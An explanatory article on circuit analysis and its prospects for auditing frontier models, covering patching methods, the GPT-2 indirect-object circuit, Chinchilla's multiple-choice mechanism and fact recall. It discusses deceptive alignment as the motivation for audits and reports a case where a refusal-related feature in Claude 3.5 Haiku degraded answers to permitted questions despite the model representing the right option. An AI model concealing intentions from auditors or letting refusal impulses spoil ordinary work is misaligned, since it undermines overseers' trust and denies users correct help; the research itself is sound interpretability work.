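# Circuit analysis at Google DeepMind and its progress toward auditing frontier AI models

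## What circuit analysis is and what an audit would ask of it

Circuit analysis is a method for finding out how a trained neural network produces a particular behaviour. A researcher picks the behaviour, say completing a certain kind of sentence, looks for the internal parts of the network that produce it, and tries to work out what each part computes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the wider attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens this attempt to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. Nobody writes the rules a language model uses to pick its next word. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good, without labelling what each number does.

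Researchers at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, have studied circuits in language models since at least 2023, mainly out of an interest in safety. Someone who can interpret a model's internals might find a dangerous disposition that doesn't show in the model's output, and an inspection of that kind would amount to an audit. Whether circuit analysis can support such an audit depends on how it works in detail, starting with the architecture of the models.

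### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next token is "Mary".

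The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream is a running total that every later component reads from and adds to, and it does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because whatever one component adds stays available to all later ones unless some component cancels it out.

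GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each attention layer has 12 heads that work in parallel, and these heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It multiplies the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average the values and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. In the example, a head whose query at the final "to" matches the key at "Mary" will bring information about Mary to the position where the model makes its prediction. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that where a head reads from (set by queries and keys) is mathematically separate from what it copies (set by values),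 so a researcher can study each on its own.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back to the stream. MLP layers have been harder to interpret than heads from the beginning. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, partly because they had made so little progress in understanding them.

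After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong name, averaged over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type. A gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

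### From image features to language models

This use of "circuit" comes from work on vision. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims that they labelled speculative. The first was that networks contain features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations (its numerical outputs on a given input) that stand for some property of the image. The second was that weights connect features into circuits. The third, for which they had only anecdotal evidence, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

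Their best example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. The weights feeding one of these neurons from an earlier, cruder curve detector are laid out in the shape of a curve, positive along it and slightly negative or zero around it, while detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron. When the group wrote such weights by hand, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. A larger circuit detects dog heads through separate pathways for heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other and later join into neurons that respond to both orientations.

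The same essay reported the main obstacle. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In another place the network has a clean car detector and then, one layer on, spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs, a phenomenon the group named superposition. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. (Sparse autoencoders, which come up later, are an attempt to undo this mixing.)

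Olah and colleagues argued that circuits were worth studying because claims about them are falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They accepted that such claims cover far less than a model's overall behaviour, but hoped that with enough effort researchers could break statements about the whole model down into statements about circuits, which an auditor would need to be able to do.

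Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic extended the programme to language in 2021, using toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Their main finding was the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head raises the logit of B when A appears again. A year later, Wang and colleagues studied a model that people had actually used, and to do so they loosened the definition of a circuit. The nodes of their circuit are whole components, mostly attention heads, instead of features. Most of the language-model work adopted this coarser sense, in which a circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour.

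### Measuring what a component does

Direct logit attribution is the cheapest of the standard tools. The final residual stream is a sum of everything the components have added to it, so the logits split into one contribution per component. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, DeepMind's study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, write the contribution of a component with output f(p) on prompt p as

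Δ = W_U f(p) / RMS

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and RMS is the overall size of the final vector, by which the model divides before unembedding. One run of the model yields the figure for every component at once. The method treats RMS as fixed, which is usually harmless but can fail when a researcher removes large components near the end. It also misses any influence that a component has by way of later components.

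Detecting that influence requires intervening on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see whether the behaviour survives. One way to do this is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output having its usual average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used averages instead. Others substitute the component's value on a different prompt, arguing that zeros and averages both push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) attribute this argument to Chan and co-workers in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

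Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, and it is much more precise than ablation when that prompt is chosen carefully. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If deleting a component makes the model less likely to answer "Rome", the component might handle English, facts in general, or this landmark. To narrow this down, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask for the location of a landmark, so a large shift picks out components that carry the difference between the two buildings.

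A small example shows why the path matters as well as the component. Suppose component A affects B both directly and through C, with C = 2A and B = 3A + C. A equals 1 on the original prompt and 2 on the other. The researcher can patch A everywhere, only where it enters B directly, or only where it enters C.

| Intervention | A as it enters B | C | B | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 5 | |
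| Patch A everywhere (total effect) | 2 | 4 | 10 | +5 |
| Patch only the path from A to B (direct effect) | 2 | 2 | 8 | +3 |
| Patch only the path through C (indirect effect) | 1 | 4 | 7 | +2 |

If the sign of C is reversed, so that C = −2A, B starts at 1. Patching A everywhere raises B only to 2, a total effect of 1, while the direct effect is still 3. Looking only at the direct effect would make A seem three times as influential as it is. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total here because everything is linear, but they may not in a real network.

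Patching a single path from component A to component B is easy in a transformer because the input to any component is a sum of earlier outputs. As Lieberum and colleagues explain, researchers can subtract A's old output from B's input and add the new one, leaving the rest of the input unchanged.

The direction of a patch matters too. "Noising" puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run and shows which components the behaviour depends on. "Denoising" puts clean activations into a corrupted run and shows which are enough to restore it. If a head works only when two earlier heads both supply their signal, noising finds both, but denoising either one alone restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, noising one head changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the head isn't involved. Heimersheim and Nanda call this asymmetry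 underrated.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, used these tools to fully or almost fully explain the Mary-and-John task. The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. One simple way to do this is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the name that remains. The group worked backward from the logits one path at a time, looking for components that carry out these steps.

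At the end of the chain they found three "Name Mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers multiplied the vectors for many names through each head's weights. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. By patching the paths into the Name Movers' queries, they then found four "S-Inhibition" heads (S for subject), which steer the Name Movers away from John. The S-Inhibition heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". Some of these were induction heads, though their job here differed from the one Elhage and colleagues had named them for. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two that consistently push against the right answer, for reasons the researchers could only guess at.

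To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the original logit gap, a measure of what they call faithfulness. But when they removed all three Name Movers from the intact model, the gap fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over. A cruder circuit without the backups and the contrary heads came closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit did, so faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit contains everything that matters.

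They therefore added a stricter test called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave alike when the removed heads were chosen at random or formed a whole class. But an automated search for the worst selection found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by 3.09, most of the original gap of 3.56. The analysis did not cover MLP layers, although removing every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task.

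The circuit did let researchers predict that repeating Mary as well would cause more errors if the model depended on spotting the repeated name. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John.

Later claims about circuits tend to follow this pattern of a narrow task, a labelled diagram and a faithfulness score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the original task as a test case, and reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate on it. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. The newer test is harder, because it probably requires the right name to rank above every other token.

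### Why a safety team wanted circuits

DeepMind's interpretability researchers were publishing circuit work by 2023. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists mechanistic interpretability as a subteam of the laboratory's alignment group. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the parent team as the main group at DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 Anthropic paper, leads the interpretability team. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the GPT-2 study, later joined it.

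In the 2023 Chinchilla paper, Lieberum and colleagues motivated circuit analysis by noting that existing methods of training and testing language models focus on behaviour. They worried most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well to conceal undesirable intentions. Behavioural tests cannot rule this out, because such a model would pass them. Researchers might detect the concealment if they could follow the model's full internal reasoning. The team also expected knowledge of internals to strengthen other forms of oversight, such as checking a model's reasoning step by step.

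The team's aims still include detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers. According to the profile, Nanda grew more pessimistic about ambitious reverse-engineering in mid-2024, well before he publicly set out a change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

### What an audit would have to deliver

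An audit investigates a particular model to establish whether it has dangerous or hidden properties, which is a different task from explaining a behaviour that has already been observed. The five requirements below are this reference's own criteria for distinguishing the two tasks, and no laboratory or regulator issued them.

An audit method should be able to find a problem that nobody named in advance, but circuit analysis in the style of the GPT-2 study starts from a known behaviour. Wang and colleagues chose the behaviour, wrote 15 sentence templates that bring it out, and had a score for success before they traced any attention heads. An auditor looking for deception may have no prompt that produces it, and so no pair of prompts to patch between.

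The explanation should also hold on inputs the auditor did not study. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results apply only to the prompts used and don't support claims about others. Even small changes to a prompt can produce behavior the original analysis did not cover. In the sentences that mention Mary twice, for example, the S-Inhibition heads also attended to her second mention. This is most of the difficulty in auditing for deception, where the concern is that a model acts differently outside the test.

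Auditors also need to know how often the method misses a problem that is present and how often it reports one that is not. Without these error rates, an audit that finds nothing gives little reassurance. To measure them, researchers have to test the method on many models where they already know the answer, such as models deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. Faithfulness and completeness scores measure only how well one proposed circuit matches one model on one kind of sentence.

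The method has to be practical on the largest models. Patching heads one by one takes a separate run for each head. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. Researchers' labor may be a bigger constraint than computing time. Wang and colleagues designed new experiments for each class of head they found, even though they were studying only one grammatical behavior in one small model.

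Finally, the method should beat simpler ones, such as questioning the model or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found their confusing sentences without the circuit, with enough effort. A fair comparison is especially hard for deception, because a deceptive model's answers and written reasoning may both mislead. Experimenters need a case where they already know what the model is hiding, and they must also give the simpler methods a serious try on it.

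## How a 70-billion-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions

The indirect-object circuit was found in a small model, and in early 2023 nobody knew whether the same tools would be useful on a model 600 times larger. That July, Lieberum and colleagues investigated this in a case study of Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each.

### Why multiple choice

The team took its questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt contained a question and four options labelled (A) to (D) and ended with "Answer: (" so that the model would put its probability on a bare letter.

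To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must work out which option is right and then find the letter that goes with it. The smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the second step. The table gives their accuracy on the standard version of the test, which puts five solved examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model size | Scored by answer letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
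| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance only when the researchers scored the text of the answers rather than their letters. It apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to choose the matching letter. To check this, the team wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches the string "concent". Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on these. The smaller models spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the right one.

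This gave the team a simple symbol-matching behaviour to study, similar to those circuit analysis had handled before but absent from the smaller models in the family. They studied only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, and left how it retrieves knowledge for later. They suspected that the small models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, rather than because the task is hard for a network. Later results support this. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and most of them could match letters to answers on a simple copying task.

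### From 5,200 components to 45

Direct logit attribution was the starting point, on six MMLU subjects that Chinchilla handles particularly well. It gives a component's contribution Δ to every logit in the vocabulary, but the choice between four letters depends only on how their logits differ. The team therefore kept the four letters and subtracted their average:

Δ_net(correct) = Δ(correct) − ¼ [Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C) + Δ(D)]

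A component that adds 2 to all four logits scores zero on this measure, while one that adds 2 to only the correct letter's logit scores 1.5. The measure therefore misses components that make the model answer with a letter by raising all four letters above the rest of the vocabulary. The team found several of these and set them aside.

Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLP layers (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. The 80% figure excludes components that consistently pushed against the correct letter, so it is not a share of the net effect.

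Attribution alone could not confirm the role of the 45 components, since a later component may cancel what an earlier one writes, so the team patched all of them together. They ran Chinchilla on one question, replaced the outputs of the 45 components with their outputs on a question that had a different correct letter, and scored the model against the second question's answer. The patch recovered most of the model's accuracy and most of its loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter). The 45 components together therefore carry enough information to determine the answer, but they may not be where the model works it out, because the results of earlier layers could reach the output through them. The test would give much the same result however the model arrived at its choice.

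### Where direct and total effects part ways

When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components one at a time, they found that a component's total effect tracked its direct effect "only somewhat".

The researchers could explain one of the mismatches between direct and total effects. Head L24 H18 (layer 24, head 18) had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because it works almost entirely through later heads. Attribution alone would have ranked it as minor.

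Other mismatches remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The team guessed that later layers might reduce logits that are too strong, but didn't test this. They also listed possible artefacts, such as those from mixing activations from two prompts and assuming a fixed RMS. For some components, the total effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. One head, L30 H26, had a median total effect of zero but a considerable effect on some questions. Nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect when the correct answer was B, and the team did not know why. They suspected that self-repair was distorting the results of patching single components.

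In principle, researchers should use total effects to exclude components whose direct effect never reaches the output. The team decided against this because the total effects were too confusing. They instead chose their 45 components using attribution and the joint patch, so the list may include some whose contribution later layers cancel.

### Four kinds of head

To learn what the 32 heads did, the researchers looked at where each one attends from the final position. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the attended token's value vector, since a head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it. The heads fell into four groups with blurred boundaries.

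"Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the correct option. "Uniform" heads spread their attention over all four labels. "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed label. "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt and are in the network's later layers, so the team guessed that they strengthen an answer already present in the residual stream.

A single letter head can't solve the task alone, because its attention hardly depends on which answer is correct. Similarly, most of the 13 MLP layers contributed strongly only when one or two particular letters were correct, and otherwise had little effect or even did some harm. Chinchilla's 68% score on the benchmark thus seems to come from a general method and several letter-specific ones, which an evaluator couldn't distinguish from the score alone.

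### From the answer's text to its letter

The correct letter heads posed a puzzle. A natural design would be to copy each label onto the text of its option, find the right text, and read the label off it. Induction heads work in roughly this way. But these heads attend to the labels themselves, and a label comes before its text. A transformer's attention only looks backward, so the position holding "B" contains nothing about what option B says. Something else must tell the head which label to pick. (There is a partial loophole, which the team noted: the position of a later label can record whether one of the earlier options was correct.)

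The team patched the paths into the queries of the correct letter heads to find the source of that information. Six heads had the strongest influence. Three of them, L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20, attend from the final position to the last token of the correct option's text, and the team named them "content gatherers". These heads sometimes divide their attention between two options, which suggests uncertainty in the model. The other three look like amplification heads.

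When the answer is B, L24 H18 attends to the end of option B's text and writes information from there into the residual stream at the final position. L40 H62, the correct letter head with the largest direct effect, forms its query from that residual stream. The query matches the key at the label "B", and the head copies that label's identity to the output, which raises the logit of B.

The copying step also depends on the MLP layers. For the head to raise B when it attends to "B", the stream at that position must encode the letter's identity in a form the head can use. Many MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, gradually build up this encoding. They do this in the same way whichever answer is correct, and different correct letter heads use different mixtures of these layers.

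Lieberum and colleagues called their full diagram a hypothesis and had not validated every part of it. They did not know how an option's meaning collects at its last token, or how the attention head L24 H18 picks the right option. They speculated that the head's query is a compressed form of the question, which the head matches against each option.

### Compressing a head to three dimensions

The team wanted to find out what information flows from L24 H18 to L40 H62, because a researcher can't predict a head's behaviour on new inputs without knowing what it responds to. Earlier circuit studies had mostly stopped at showing that information flows between heads.

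They collected queries and keys for each correct letter head on 1,024 prompts, taking the queries at the final position and the keys at the four labels. They then split each vector into its average over the dataset (μ) and its deviation from that average on the prompt in question (δ). The attention score becomes a sum of four terms:

q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

The first two terms contain only the average key, so they are the same for all four labels and can't favour any of them. The third could favour a label if the average query picked up some general mark of correctness in the keys, but it carried almost no information about the answer. The choice between labels therefore depends almost entirely on the remaining term, the product of the two deviations. The team guessed that the average query instead serves to distinguish labels from all other tokens.

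Next the researchers used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the queries and keys of Chinchilla's heads vary most. Three directions, out of 128 dimensions, captured about 65–80% of the variation. When the researchers computed the heads' attention from these three directions alone, the heads did as well on MMLU questions as with all 128 dimensions.

In three dimensions, the keys of L40 H62 form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each label. The queries for a given correct answer point toward the matching corner but scatter more, perhaps because they reflect the model's uncertainty. Four points always fit into three dimensions, so a head that only tells four labels apart needs no more. The compression is good evidence that the head does only this on these prompts, but it doesn't show how the head tells the labels apart.

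### Changing the labels

The team guessed that the three directions encode a label's position in a list. If so, the second label would have much the same key whether it was B, E or 2. To test this, they changed the prompts and checked whether the compressed heads still worked.

Replacing the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons made no real difference, nor did removing the prompt's opening line. A token's absolute position in the text could not be the explanation either, because the team patched between questions of different lengths. But when the labels were random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

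Results were worse still with number labels, but they are harder to interpret because Chinchilla could not do the task well with labels 1 to 4 even without intervention. The correct letter heads also seemed to contribute nothing. The team noticed, without studying it systematically, that these heads directed almost no attention to the number labels, although the values at those positions looked intact. The explanation didn't predict this failure, but the heads stopped working on the same prompts where the model did, as one would expect if the model relies on them.

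The geometry of the keys and queries explains part of what went wrong with the random letters. The keys for the new labels still pointed in nearly the same directions as the original ones, and the queries mostly did too, with cosine similarities usually above 0.6. But they were shorter, meaning closer to the average.

A small calculation shows how much length can matter. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from Chinchilla. Take four keys at the corners of a tetrahedron and a query that points exactly at one of them. If the dot product with the matching key is s, the dot product with each of the other three is −s/3. The softmax then gives the matching key an attention weight of

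e^s / (e^s + 3e^(−s/3))

The correct label gets about 95% of the attention at s = 3. At s = 1 it gets about 56%, and each wrong label gets about 15%. The query points in the same direction in both cases. Because the dot product depends on the lengths of both the query and the keys, s falls from 3 to 1 if both shrink to 58% of their original length. If the head copies every letter equally strongly, its net push toward the correct letter falls by more than half. A researcher who compared only directions would conclude that the feature had carried over to the new labels intact.

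Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use a fairly general feature for an item's place in a list and something specific to A, B, C and D. A commenter on an informal summary that Nanda posted gave a reason to expect this mixture. If the second option in the training data is always labeled B, then "look for B" and "look for the second option" select the same option, so training doesn't push the network to separate them.

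The researchers also tried to describe what a correct letter head does in a few lines of code, with variables named for item numbers and token identities. They found the names only approximately correct. For example, the code can't be used to predict what the head would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D, because that depends on the exact lengths and angles of the vectors. They thought such code might be enough for a coarse account of a circuit, but that a detailed account would probably have to use the linear algebra. Auditors need to predict behaviour on unusual inputs, and the code is inadequate for that.

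### The verdict in 2023

Attribution, patching and the inspection of attention patterns all worked on a 70-billion-parameter model. Nanda, who was neither a main contributor nor the main adviser, wrote that nothing fundamental had broken at scale, though the engineering had been painful. He guessed that features have messy semantics in models of every size, which made him somewhat more confident that researchers could do most of this work on small models, where experiments run much faster.

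The amount of labour required was less encouraging. He described the project as a "many month manual slog", and both he and the paper called for automated ways of finding circuits. Those months went into the last stage of one narrow task. The part of the network that decides which option is true remained unexplored, and it would probably matter more for a safety audit than the choice of letter. The paper described the results as relatively noisy and at times contradictory. It limited its claims to MMLU questions, although largely the same components turned up on the synthetic questions that need no knowledge.

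### Later work on the same mechanism

The team left open whether other models use a similar algorithm, but in outline they seem to. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The probes could identify the winning option's place in the list right after the last option, but could identify its letter only later, close to the point where the model answers. When the researchers shuffled the labels and left the options in order, the early signal followed the option, while the late signal followed the letter. This fits the order of events in Chinchilla, where the content gatherers act before the correct letter heads.

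The details vary between models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, two of their models first raised the scores of A, B, C and D and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model mixed up an option's position with the alphabetical order of its label, while the 3-billion-parameter model relied more on position alone.

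Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, returned to a model of Chinchilla's size, Llama-70B, and to the problem of how a model finds the right item in the first place. They took the query vectors of a set of heads from a prompt that asks for the fruit in a list, and inserted them into a prompt that asks for the vehicle in a different list. The model then named the fruit in the second list. Across many such pairs the transplant worked 86% of the time, and it carried over to choosing people by profession. It failed almost completely for finding a rhyme. For the multiple-choice version of the task, disabling 45 of these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 0.4%, while disabling 45 random heads changed nothing. (A model that merely guessed among the options would do far better than 0.4%, so the intervention probably did more than hide which option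 was right.)

These queries look much like the compressed question that the Chinchilla team had imagined. But Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model uses them mainly when the question follows the list. When the question comes first, as it does in MMLU, transplanting the queries had almost no effect. The model instead appears to mark each item as a match or not while reading it, and to look up the mark at the end. If Chinchilla worked the same way, the team's guess about L24 H18 was probably wrong for the prompts they studied.

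In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes. Their main experiments were on Llama-3-70B, though the largest model in this line of work has 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the answer is coffee. The researchers patched the final position with activations from another story, where the answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if the patch carried the answer itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", so at that stage the patch carried a pointer to the first item, which the model then looked up in the original story. This is much clearer evidence for a "place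 in the list" feature than the Chinchilla study found.

The same patterns appeared in Llama-3.1-405B, but Prakash and colleagues had only enough computing resources to patch whole activation vectors in that model, not the smaller subspaces they had isolated in the 70-billion-parameter one. The stories are very simple, and each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly. On a second, more natural set of stories, Llama-3-70B again used pointers but stored them in substantially different directions. A tool built to read the pointer in one setting might therefore fail to read it in the other, much as Chinchilla's three directions only partly carried over to new labels.

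Anthropic has studied multiple-choice answering in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size it has not published. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) expanded attention scores into products of parts, as the Chinchilla team had done, but used learned features with readable labels instead of averages and deviations. On a question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads that pick out option B responded to "correct answer" features on that option's tokens. Suppressing these features there and adding them to another option changed the letter the model gave. The method explains the score at each position separately, so a researcher still has to go through the scores by hand to learn why a head attended to one position rather than another.

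Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, then applied this account to a problem closer to safety. They gave the same model 129 two-option questions, which it answered perfectly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, but a feature connected with refusing and redirecting requests was interfering with the heads that select the answer. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%. The group presented the work as preliminary, and they knew about the behaviour before they looked inside the model. Still, the result goes further than the Chinchilla work because the internal evidence shows that the model usually represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, which its output alone could not establish.

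Researchers still patch heads one by one on multiple-choice prompts, for example to study why a hint sways a model's answer. In one experiment in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), patching three heads that attend to the hinted letter reversed 17 of 76 swayed answers, while patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10.

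## How models recall facts and state their confidence

The Chinchilla study explained how a model gets from the right option to its letter, but not how it determines which option is right. Five months later, DeepMind's interpretability team studied the simplest version of that problem, the recall of a single fact. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this recall down to individual neurons and mostly failed. A 2026 study from the same laboratory examined when a model forms the confidence it reports in an answer, and where it stores that confidence. This did not require explaining individual neurons, and the results were clearer.

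### Which sport an athlete plays

Most circuits that researchers had explained by 2023 consisted of a few attention heads. Nanda and colleagues wanted to study one that ran through MLP layers and involved superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons. They expected the model to store facts this way because it always benefits from storing more of them. People's names seemed especially suitable because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player, so the model has to combine the two.

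The team chose Pythia 2.8B, an open model and the smallest they found that could name the right sport for many athletes. Each prompt gave one example (Tiger Woods and golf) and then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The dataset had 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, limited to those for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability. They acknowledged that this filter could let in some lucky guesses.

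In the second post of the series, Google DeepMind's researchers worked backward from the logits, patching in activations from prompts about athletes who play other sports. The most important component, head L16 H20, attends from the end of the prompt to the last token of the name and copies the sport from there, so the model must have identified the sport by that token. Multiplying the head's weights by the unembedding vectors for the three sports gives a linear probe that needs no training data. The team applied this probe to earlier layers and removed whatever wasn't needed for the task.

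| Version of the circuit | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Original model (100% because of the filter) | 100% |
| Probe replaces everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Also no text before the name and no attention after layer 1, read at layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, read at layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

The remaining algorithm is short. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the surname's position. MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, turn the combined name into a vector from which the probe can decode the sport. For two-token names, the input to these layers is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

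The outline agrees with *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues had traced how information about the subject of a fact reaches the prediction. The last step is more complicated than a single head would suggest, though. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models recall facts by adding up the contributions of several independent mechanisms, each of which pushes toward the right answer.

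### Two guesses about the neurons

The team most wanted to explain the lookup in layers 2 to 6. It has to work like a logical AND, because the fact that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball doesn't imply that a Michael Duncan does. A single neuron can compute an AND. If a and b are 1 when the first name and surname, respectively, are present and 0 otherwise, then max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both names are present.

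The simplest hypothesis was therefore that many neurons each detect certain athletes' full names directly from the tokens and output every fact the model has stored about those athletes. Google DeepMind's third post lists three predictions of this hypothesis, all of which were wrong.

If every neuron reads the tokens directly, the five MLP layers work in parallel and don't need each other's output. But accuracy fell when the researchers cut the connections between them, especially those from layer 2. (This alone was weak evidence, since a layer that merely rescales the tokens in a fixed way would produce the same damage.)

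The team also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about a given athlete. They found nine facts that Pythia could recall about Michael Jordan, including his college, shirt number and film, and removed neurons one at a time. A neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both are years.

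The last prediction was that the neurons feeding L16 H20 compute the AND themselves. To check it, the team measured how far a neuron's response to a full name exceeds what the two halves would give separately:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Keith Jordan) − E(Michael Smith) + E(Keith Smith)

E is the neuron's average activation, and Keith and Smith stand for any other names. A neuron that simply adds up evidence from the two names scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while a neuron that computes an AND scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The researchers then measured how much of the total excess arises inside the neuron, rather than being already present in its input. The median share was about 23%, so earlier layers had done most of the combining. They warned against relying too heavily on such a complicated measurement, although the result held under different set-ups.

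Their other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", addresses a problem that arises when a network represents a full name by adding its first and last names. The inputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan then have the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If a neuron's weighted input is 2 for each real player, the weighted inputs for the two invented names also total 4, so at least one is 2 or more. A neuron that fires on both players will therefore fire on at least one invented name. The network could avoid this by first scrambling ("hashing") each full name into its own direction, nearly at right angles to all the others. Later layers could then map these directions to sports.

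The probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fairly smoothly across layers, though with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. With pure hashing, the probe should find no information about the sport until the lookup begins, and its accuracy should then jump. The MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, whereas hashing should treat both alike. However, the MLP layers did break up the additive structure of the names, as hashing should, in most cases removing 60–70% of it.

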